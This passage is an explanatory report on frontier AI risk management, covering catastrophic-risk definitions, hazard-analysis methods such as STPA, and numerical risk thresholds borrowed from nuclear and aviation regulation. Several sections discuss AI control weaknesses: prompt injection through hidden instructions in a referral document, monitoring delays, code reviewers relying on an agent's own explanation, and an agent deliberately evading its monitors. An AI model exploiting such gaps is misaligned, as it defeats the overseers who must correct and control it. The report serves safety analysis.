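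The list of three behaviours narrows the definition more than the numbers do. Suppose one model gives wrong drug doses in many hospitals on the same day and 1,000 patients die, twenty times the cut-off. The risk would probably fall outside the definition, because a wrong dose is not a weapon, an escape from control or, without intent, one of the listed crimes. Yet correlated failure comes first on Barrett and colleagues' list, and the California legislature mentions malfunctions in its own findings. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model also seems to fall outside the definition, because a human is supervising.

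### Systemic risk in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has no category called catastrophic risk. Its nearest equivalent is "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines without a number. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.
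- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

Under the EU AI Act, a harm can count as a systemic risk even if nobody dies, and it does not have to come from a single incident. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* shows, but its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum severity.

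The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties, adds some detail. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes examples that include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. According to an analysis of the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer still judges how likely and how severe each risk is and whether it is acceptable. A developer in Europe therefore has more kinds of harm to consider than one in California, and more freedom to conclude that a particular harm is not serious enough to count.

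### Four hard cases

The differences are clearest with harms that do not look like a typical disaster. All four of these cases are imaginary:

- **Erosion:** Over fifteen years, people use general-purpose models to flood courts, councils and newspapers with convincing fabrications, until most citizens no longer believe election results.
- **Small harms:** A model that banks and welfare offices rely on gives bad advice that costs 5 million people $300 each, or $1.5 billion in total.
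- **Money:** An AI agent acting without supervision steals $2 billion from a payments company. Nobody is hurt.
- **Outage:** Twice a year, a faulty model update stops card payments and hospital bookings across a country for a day. Then everything works again.

| Case | NIST scale with the Berkeley factors | California and New York | EU systemic risk | Deaths or life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | High, if the assessor treats a long trend as an event | No | Probably | No usable estimate |
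| Small harms | Low for each person, high in total | No | Probably, if the general-purpose model is at fault | Few |
| Money | High | Yes | Possibly | None |
| Outage | Moderate or high, depending on how badly services suffer | No | Possibly | Probably few |

The erosion case does not fit the California and New York definition because it involves no single incident, no count of victims and no damaged property. On NIST's scale, whether it counts as catastrophic depends on the assessor. The original guide lists damage to trust among harms to the nation, but it rates "threat events", and a fifteen-year decline is hard to describe as an event.

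In the small-harms case, the total exceeds California's billion dollars, but it comes from millions of separate conversations. Bad advice is also not one of the three behaviours. In Europe, the answer depends on what caused the errors. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits its safety chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and does not apply it to AI systems. If a bank's own software caused the errors, other parts of the law would have to cover them.

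The theft is the only case that clearly meets the California definition, and the one that an estimate of deaths would miss. But if the agent had instead caused a $2 billion fall in the company's share price without taking or damaging anything, the loss would not count.

The outage raises the question of whether a reversible harm should count as a catastrophe. The definition of systemic risk does not mention reversibility, but the EU's reporting rules do. Developers that sign the Code must report within two days if a model has led to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A shop being unable to take cards for a day would probably not meet that test. It makes sense to treat such events differently because people can learn from an outage that happens twice a year and keep paper forms ready, but they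 cannot practise for an event that leaves no chance to recover. However, if hospitals cannot treat patients during an outage, some of the harm will be permanent even after the computers come back.

### Severity classes in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe sort the possible failures of a large aircraft into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a small number of people on board. Engineers assign a class before the aircraft flies, and the class determines how rare the failure must be.

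Aviation's definitions, like NIST's, are descriptions rather than numbers. They work better because everyone is describing the same thing. The harm is mostly limited to one aircraft with a known number of seats, and engineers know what happens when both engines stop. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower in aviation, where a failure that kills two people can qualify, so a developer that borrows aviation's vocabulary has to say whose definition it is using.

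The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island in 1979 was a level 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7. Unlike aviation's classes, the scale applies to events that have already happened.

The nuclear scale's tenfold steps would help with AI because they separate the worst events, which NIST's scale groups into its top two levels. An AI version could continue upwards from 50 victims to 500, 5,000 and so on. The nuclear scale also relies partly on how much radioactive material escaped, which instruments can measure within days, whereas cancers may take decades to appear. A similar early measure would help with AI, but there is no comparable quantity. A developer can count how many people use a model or how many hospitals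 depend on it, but neither figure measures how much harm will follow.

### Whether harm to rights and institutions should count

California's definition deliberately leaves out most harm to rights and institutions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as focusing on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In its findings, the legislature calls for "targeted interventions" that avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A narrow definition is also easier to enforce, because a court can count victims more easily than it can measure trust.

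Barrett and colleagues take the wider view because they think many individual harms can add up to a catastrophe. If a single theft of $1.5 billion is a catastrophe, it is not obvious why the same loss matters less when it is spread over 5 million poorer people. They also suggest adding social scientists and historians to the assessment team to look for structural risks, which emerge when an AI system interacts with other systems in society. Engineers are unlikely to find these risks by testing a model in isolation.

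Much of the disagreement is about what happens once a harm is labeled catastrophic. NIST's framework calls for development and deployment to stop when catastrophic risks are present. If slow damage to public trust counted, this guidance could apply to almost every widely used model, and companies would probably ignore it. If the label only requires a developer to investigate and document the risk, a wide definition is much less burdensome and may help developers find harms they would miss under a narrow one.

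A description that includes rights and institutions is the better guide to what a developer should look for, but a number is better for deciding when the developer must stop or report, because it is harder to argue around. California's definition also has gaps unrelated to rights. Legislators could keep the figure of 50 but add serious malfunctions to the list of behaviours, and count all the harm that one fault causes within a year instead of in a single incident. The thousand patients with the wrong doses would then count, and the 5 million people with the bad advice might too, but the slow loss of trust in elections still would not.

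## Finding the hazards before they cause harm

If an organisation misses a hazard during identification, the later steps of the cycle won't cover it. Nobody will rate its severity, estimate its likelihood, compare it with the risk criteria, pay for a safeguard or check that the safeguard works. A bad estimate at least leaves an entry that a reviewer can question. If the nursery manager forgets the relief cook, she can do the rest of her assessment perfectly and the cook who works on Fridays still won't know about the allergy.

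Past incidents are less useful than usual for identifying AI hazards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Databases also can't include events that haven't happened yet, so developers have to imagine hazards as well as look them up, and they need a method for imagining them.

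### Misuse cases and the Berkeley procedure

In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues begin with the use that the designer intended, which most teams have already written down. They then ask for a list of other beneficial uses and a list of misuse cases. For example, the hospital tool that drafts discharge letters is designed to read a patient's record and write a letter that includes the medicines to take at home. A hospital doctor checks and signs the letter, and the patient's family doctor prescribes from it.

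Other beneficial uses include those the hospital might want to pursue and those its staff might try without asking. Nurses might have the tool translate letters into Polish, and a research team might use it to find patients for a trial. Barrett and colleagues suggest finding such uses by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at what competitors do. Listing these uses matters because a more sensitive use can raise the risk of a system whose original purpose seemed harmless.

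A misuse case, an idea from cybersecurity, is any way an outsider or authorised user could misuse the system, on purpose or by accident. The team can list accidents and attacks together because one safeguard often stops both. For example, software that rejects any dose above the safe maximum will do so whether the dose was mistyped or forged. The team also notes whether each attacker is targeting the tool or using it to attack something else. Somebody might hide instructions in a referral document, hoping the tool will follow them, or an employee might have the tool write a convincing letter to get opioids from a pharmacy.

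Under the guidance, people from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics should work on both lists. Security staff join them for misuse cases, and marketing and sales staff for beneficial uses. Sales staff are a sensible choice because they hear what customers would like to do with the product long before the engineers do. Researchers and outside stakeholders are optional. Barrett and colleagues also want a hotline, web form or email address where staff and outsiders can report misuse, with protection for those who do.

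The team lists beneficial uses no later than the planning and design stage. It looks for potential misuses at every stage and at least yearly, as it does for the rest of the risk assessment. If testers discover in May that the model can read handwriting, that ability may allow misuses that nobody could have listed in January. The team records every risk it identifies in the risk register, including those it can't measure. Barrett and colleagues warn against concentrating on the most likely scenarios and ignoring new or extreme ones.

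Some changes cannot wait for the annual review, so the team names in advance the events that would force a reassessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if monitoring showed that a safeguard was not working, or if much more powerful AI systems or cloud computing arrived sooner than expected. The hospital might choose these triggers:

- The software firm replaces the underlying model.
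- Doctors change fewer than 1 in 100 drafts for a month.
- A ward starts using the tool for children.

The low rate of changes could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them. If the hospital has decided in advance to investigate a rate this low, nobody can explain it away.

The procedure explains who should look for hazards and when more clearly than it explains how. It relies mostly on brainstorming and on existing catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS, which lists known ways of attacking AI systems. Both are good at finding hazards that participants already know about or that have already been documented, but less good at finding new ones. AI companies have had the same weakness. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but described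 no systematic method for identifying hazards.

### Four established methods, tried on the hospital tool

High-hazard industries use structured methods that force a team to consider possibilities it would otherwise skip. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, why, what would follow and what would catch the failure. For the hospital tool, the parts include the feed from patient records, the model, the doctor's screen and the mailing system. The feed could drop the last day's entries, for example, so that the letter lists a drug a doctor stopped that morning.

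Many FMEA worksheets score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If the dropped entries score 8, 3 and 6, the product is 144. A failure that could kill many people but hardly ever happens might score 10, 1 and 6, for a product of 60, and rank lower. Anyone using FMEA for catastrophic risk has to look at the severity column separately.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the systems-safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a more basic objection. Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits hardware, which fails at random and at rates engineers have measured. Software fails systematically, so the same conditions produce the same error until somebody changes the design. Engineers can't reliably predict a trained model's errors even from its design, which determines how the model learns but not what it learns. FMEA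 would still work well for the hospital's servers, but if the team listed "gives wrong dose" as a failure of the model, they would have no failure rate to look up.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team starts from what should happen at each step and applies a fixed set of guidewords to identify possible deviations. The table shows five of these guidewords applied to the step in which the medicine list passes from the patient's record to the letter.

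| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The letter lists no medicines | The record feed times out |
| More | A dose is ten times too high | The model misreads a decimal point |
| Less | One medicine is missing | The model shortens a long list |
| Other than | The list belongs to another patient | The doctor has two records open |
| Late | The letter arrives after the family doctor has renewed the old prescription | Letters wait all weekend for a signature |

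A group brainstorming about AI would probably not have thought of the weekend. But HAZOP needs a clear statement of what should happen at each step. The hospital has one for medicine lists, but the developer of the underlying model cannot write one for every question anybody might ask. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set HAZOP aside in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, partly for this reason and partly because it does not account for adversaries.

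Bow-tie analysis uses a diagram with one unwanted event in the middle, such as a letter with a dangerous dose leaving the hospital. Lines connect the event to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The two halves are simplified fault and event trees, which engineers also use to estimate likelihood. The team draws its safeguards as barriers across the lines. The automatic dose check and the doctor's signature go on the left, and the pharmacist who queries odd prescriptions and the phone number on the letter go on the right.

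A manager can quickly see which lines in a bow-tie diagram have no barrier. But the diagram can also overstate how well the hospital is protected. If the doctor and the pharmacist both rely on a summary that the model wrote, the diagram shows two barriers when the hospital has only one. A bow-tie also needs a central event, and some harms don't have one. For instance, doctors might gradually lose the habit of checking medicine lists themselves.

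### Looking for unsafe interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how people, software and organisations direct one another, even when no part is broken. Mylius describes its four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, it draws the control structure, meaning who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Third, it asks how each instruction could become unsafe. Fourth, it asks why that might happen. In STPA, a "hazard" is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as a medical tool staying in use while it writes wrong doses.

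One instruction in the hospital is the order to suspend the tool, which the head of medication safety can give. STPA asks four questions about it:

- **What if she doesn't give the order?** Reports of wrong doses accumulate, but she believes that only the IT department may switch the tool off.
- **What if giving it causes harm?** She suspends the tool during a busy night shift, and patients go home without letters.
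- **What if it comes at the wrong time?** She suspends the tool on Thursday, after 300 faulty letters have gone out.
- **What if it lasts too long or not long enough?** She lifts the suspension before the software firm has fixed the fault.

The team then looks for reasons the order might come on Thursday. For example, family doctors may send their complaints to a mailbox that a clerk opens once a week. The model, the mailbox and the clerk are all working as the hospital planned, so an FMEA of the parts could easily miss the problem.

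Steve Barrett (not the Berkeley author), Bruvere and colleagues (2025) likewise argue, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, that an AI component can behave exactly as trained and still create a hazard. But their approach takes the AI system as given and does not help a company decide whether to build a more capable one.

The best evidence that STPA is worth the effort comes from outside AI. Google piloted it on the reliability of its services, with two engineers working part-time for five months. Google judged in hindsight that finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems, and thinks other systematic methods might work just as well.

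Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked at more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for assessing catastrophic AI risk. They excluded many that engineers had developed for hardware reliability. They recommended bow-ties for their simplicity and focus on safeguards, and more cautiously encouraged companies to use STPA. They also warned that the ten techniques together would not be enough without tests of what models can do.

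Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for making people more reliable at routine tasks, because in 2023 no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They said companies should reconsider if employees began overseeing dangerous AI systems. The exclusion is now out of date, because checking an agent's code is a routine task at companies that use AI agents to write their own software, and a reviewer may have dozens of changes to get through in a morning. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied how people in such jobs lose concentration.

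### What the newer analyses found inside AI companies

Most company frameworks are built around what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or speed up AI research. Ziosi and colleagues found that these frameworks pay less systematic attention to how people connect and deploy the model, which is where STPA starts.

When Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside a company, some of the causes he found had little to do with the model, and a capability test could not reveal them. Managers under commercial pressure might let an important project finish before shutting down a misbehaving agent, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.

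Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct a typical frontier AI company that lets an agent write code for the company's own systems. They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, including activity logs, automated monitoring, restricted access and human review of new code before it is added. They then applied STPA and two related methods, one that checks published plans for gaps and one that examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create a danger.

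The published plans named no one responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, keeping the access rules up to date, or pausing or restricting an agent. One named role could expand an agent's deployment before an audit was complete, but no named role could reduce it. The companies may well have people with these responsibilities and not mention them, but outsiders cannot check. California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and send the state summaries.

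STPA also identified problems with timing. An order to stop an agent can be correct but arrive after the damage is done, because the warning was waiting in a queue or approval took too long. Carlucci and colleagues noted that a 30-minute monitoring delay should be compared with how fast agents act.

Other problems build up slowly. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, delete alerts that have never caught anything and review more code each month with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the safeguards. A new model can also weaken them overnight if the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. Reviewers can miss problems too, because they usually read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. Even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of asking what else the code does.

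Carlucci and colleagues present these as candidates for a company to investigate and have not confirmed that any of them occurs. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts would have produced a different list. They did not rank the problems because there is no public data on how often they happen. Their method for slow drift assumes that everyone, including the agent, is doing their best, so it would not find an agent that was deliberately evading its monitors, and developers still need to test models for that.

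A finding is more useful when software can act on it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose turning STPA results into rules on where an agent may send data and in what order it may use its tools. In the hospital, such a rule could stop the tool from sending a letter to any address not in the patient's record.

### Why a general-purpose model has no operating envelope

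All four methods are easier to use on a system with known limits. An airliner is designed to carry people between airports, within an operating envelope of permitted speeds, altitudes, weights and weather. Engineers look for hazards inside the envelope and treat leaving it as a hazard too. A general-purpose model has neither a specified function nor an envelope. The same model can draft a discharge letter, plan a wedding and look for flaws in a water company's software.

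Khlaaf thinks evaluators should supply the missing limits. She borrows an idea from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. In her view, evaluators who try to assess a model for all conceivable tasks are taking on an intractable problem that they don't need to solve first.

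She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would specify the application, then consider the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause harm, the groups that the law protects from discrimination and the assets at stake. In one of her examples, developers train a skin-cancer detector on too few images of darker skin, and the system misses cancers. Her lists contain 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 133 combinations for a single application, without counting the users.

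For the hospital, the domain might be letters in English for adults on general wards, excluding chemotherapy, with a doctor signing each one. The team could then test the tool on those letters and have it refuse the rest. Policy can also set limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. Under that proposal, any safety guarantee lapses as soon as the system leaves its domain.

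The usual reply is that the worst hazards lie outside any domain a company would write down. Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies must look beyond intended uses, since criminals will not keep to them. Barrett and colleagues wrote their guidance so that a developer could assess a model before knowing all its uses, while safeguards are cheaper and easier to add. Assessing one application at a time can also hide the risk of correlated failure, because a hospital, for example, would not notice how many others depend on the same model.

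Another problem is that people disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare developing frontier AI with building a bridge. Bridge builders know before they start that a collapse may be deadly but will not kill a billion people. But leading AI developers themselves discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction.

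Khlaaf's argument is strongest for deployers. A hospital can choose the domain in which it uses a tool, enforce that limit and notice when the tool is used outside it. The developer can do this only in part, by refusing some requests and cutting off some customers, and it loses even that control once people can download the model. It therefore needs a list of hazards for the model itself, drawn up without knowing every use, as Barrett and colleagues propose. Neither list replaces the other, because the hospital is unlikely to discover that the model can help design a pathogen, and the developer is unlikely to hear about the mailbox that a clerk opens once a week.

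### Orphan risks

A company can also find a hazard and later drop it. Andrew Maynard's paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard calls a risk an orphan when it matters to society but no longer has a proper place in a company's process.

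His main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework listed it as one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a new document OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

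Maynard sees little sign that the danger itself had suddenly grown in the meantime. He concludes that four filters determine which risks stay in the documents companies write for themselves: whether they can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether someone can audit it, and how much addressing it would put them at a disadvantage to competitors. The table applies his filters to three hazards, with illustrative entries.

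| Hazard | Measurable? | Severe? | Auditable? | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Partly, by testing the model | Yes | Yes, an outsider can repeat the tests | Low, since few customers need such help |
| Manipulation of voters | Poorly, since many things change people's votes | Not if severity means deaths or dollars | Partly | High, since many customers want persuasive writing |
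| Nobody with the authority to pause an agent | Not by testing the model | Only if something else goes wrong | Yes, by asking for a name | High, since a pause costs time |

The weapon passes every filter, which is consistent with its prominence in company frameworks. The missing authority to pause would be the easiest of the three to audit, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone named in the public documents as having that authority.

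The persuasion case is better evidence for the severity filter, which is the reason OpenAI gave, than for competitive cost, which Maynard has to infer. OpenAI kept working on persuasion after it took the risk off the list, but it stopped publishing thresholds and committing in advance to particular responses. Maynard developed the paper from an earlier version he produced with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies he compares.

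Barrett and colleagues' procedure would have kept persuasion in the risk register, since it includes harm to democratic institutions and does not let a team drop a risk for being hard to measure. OpenAI at least removed persuasion publicly and gave a reason. If a workshop raises a hazard and a manager deletes it before publication, outsiders will not know it was raised. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should record how its contents change between versions. If it also recorded who deleted each entry and why, an auditor could tell whether the company had dealt with a hazard or deleted it because it was inconvenient.

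## How much risk is too much

Once a hazard is in the risk register, somebody has to decide whether the organisation can accept the risk. Risk criteria are the standards for making that decision. The nursery manager's criterion was that there should be no realistic chance of a severe allergic reaction. Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and chemical works have set numerical criteria, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

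### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests, as an example, that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do. A company might add safeguards or stop once a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

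A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold, or the reverse. If the nerve-agent model runs on an isolated computer that only three vetted chemists use, it crosses the capability threshold but adds very little risk. A weaker model that half a country's hospitals rely on might cross no capability threshold and still kill thousands of people by failing everywhere at once. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

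Training compute is an even rougher proxy for risk. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use such a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took years to put a number on acceptable risk. Until 1975, no method existed for calculating the overall risk of an American reactor, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The NRC held two workshops, published a proposal for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in 1986.

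The policy starts with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
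- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the plant may add an annual risk of death of no more than 1 in 2 million.

To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to trace an accident from its cause, such as a failed pump, to the doses people receive, accounting for factors such as wind direction. The NRC therefore also uses an easier measure, the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. A country with 100 reactors exactly at that limit could expect one such accident a century. Even then, most of the radioactive material should stay inside the containment building, and the NRC's advisers wanted no more than a 1 in 10 chance of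 the containment failing after core damage. Together, these figures allow a release about once in 100,000 reactor-years.

Core damage is a substitute for deaths in roughly the way a capability threshold is a substitute for risk. Each comes earlier in the chain of events and is easier to assess. But a limit on a substitute can be stricter or looser than the goal it stands for. The NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" before concluding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the NRC let them stop.

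Reactor operators must comply with detailed engineering rules, and the NRC uses these numerical goals to help judge whether those rules are good enough. It does not license reactors by the goals. The 1986 policy "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the NRC decided that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Under guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a short calculation:

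1. In the 1970s, airliners had about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*.
2. About 10% of accidents had to do with aircraft systems, which makes four per 10 million hours.
3. To improve on that record, the objective for all systems together became less than one accident per 10 million hours.
4. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

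Accounts differ on the historical accident rate. The training company Sassofia (2024) puts it at about one serious accident per million hours. Ten percent of that is one per 10 million hours, so on this account the objective only matched the old record. The figure of 100 failures is also a round-number assumption. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

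The limit also applies to each possible failure separately, so the total risk is higher than the limit suggests. An airline group with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 3 million flight hours annually. If one failure is exactly at the limit, the group can expect it about once in 333 years. If all 100 possible failures are at the limit, the group can expect a catastrophic failure of some kind about every three years. Real aircraft may do much better, since the limit is a maximum.

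Where nobody can calculate a probability, aviation regulators set other kinds of requirements. In its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from probability requirements because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For some brake failures, it limits the consequence by requiring that no single failure more than double the aircraft's stopping distance.

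### The British bands and ALARP

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risk into three bands. The boundaries in the table come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and the duties come partly from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards.

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What the company must do |
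|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or normally stop |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep to up-to-date good practice |

ALARP means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 200 people live beside a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. Over 25 years, that comes to an expected 0.05 deaths. A new valve would halve the risk and so prevent 0.025 deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £50,000. A valve that costs £60,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company still has to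 fit it because £60,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £50,000. It would not have to build a £5 million blast wall that reduced the risk by the same amount.

The bands combine two moral ideas. The upper limit protects everyone equally, whatever the benefits of the activity, while the middle band allows costs to be weighed against benefits. HSE thinks a purely economic test is inadequate because it sets no upper limit on what one person may have to bear.

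HSE treats its numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". Public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1.51 million chance a year of being killed by gas, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a much higher risk than average. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historical death rate was low.

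### From 50 deaths to a million

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. If an accident at a single major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE considers the risk intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

A simple way to extend this to larger accidents is to keep the expected number of deaths a year the same. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many, so the accident would have to be 20,000 times as rare, or once in 100 million years.

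The proportional rule treats one accident that kills a million people as no worse than 20,000 accidents that each kill 50. Many people would consider the single accident worse. When the NRC's advisers drafted safety goals in 1980, they wanted early deaths in a rare, large accident to count for somewhat more than the same number spread over small accidents. The table compares the proportional rule with a stricter one, in which an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times as rare.

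| Deaths in one accident | Limit per year, in proportion | Limit per year, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The two rules start from the same point but give results that differ by a factor of 20,000. Limits set by actual regulators differ by even more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British limits for transporting dangerous substances were 100,000 times looser than Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels.

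HSE also based its criterion on a local case, Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements, and Parliament discussed the reports. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, likewise explains that the nuclear limits need not apply to other industries, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

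An event that kills a million people could also destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that help people recover from smaller disasters, so the death count may understate the harm. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. The limit also applies to a single site, whereas the public would face the combined risk from every AI developer. The calculation shows roughly how strict a familiar standard would be at this scale, but a regulator cannot work out from it what the limit should be.

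### The Berkeley thresholds for intolerable risk

Barrett and colleagues made setting thresholds one of their nine minimum steps but left the figures to developers. In February 2025, several members of the same Berkeley group proposed thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, discrimination and economic disruption. They were responding partly to a promise 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable.

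Most of Raman and colleagues' thresholds are about capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious purposes than sources such as the internet and scientific papers. For cyberattacks, it reaches the threshold if it is skilled enough to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. In examples that include likelihood, they leave the numbers as x, y and z for others to fill in.

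Their advice on safety margins is more specific. Since estimates are uncertain and safeguards unreliable, they want developers to set limits well short of the point of danger:

- **Stop early:** If human-expert ability would be dangerous, a developer could set the threshold halfway there, especially for a model that people will be able to download.
- **Discount safeguards:** Some thresholds should apply to the model without its protections, because users can often get round them or remove them with further training.
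- **Use the pessimistic end of the estimate:** Suppose the limit is a 20-point improvement in what beginners can do. A test finds 12 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 22. The average passes, but the range includes the limit, so the developer should test more people before it proceeds.
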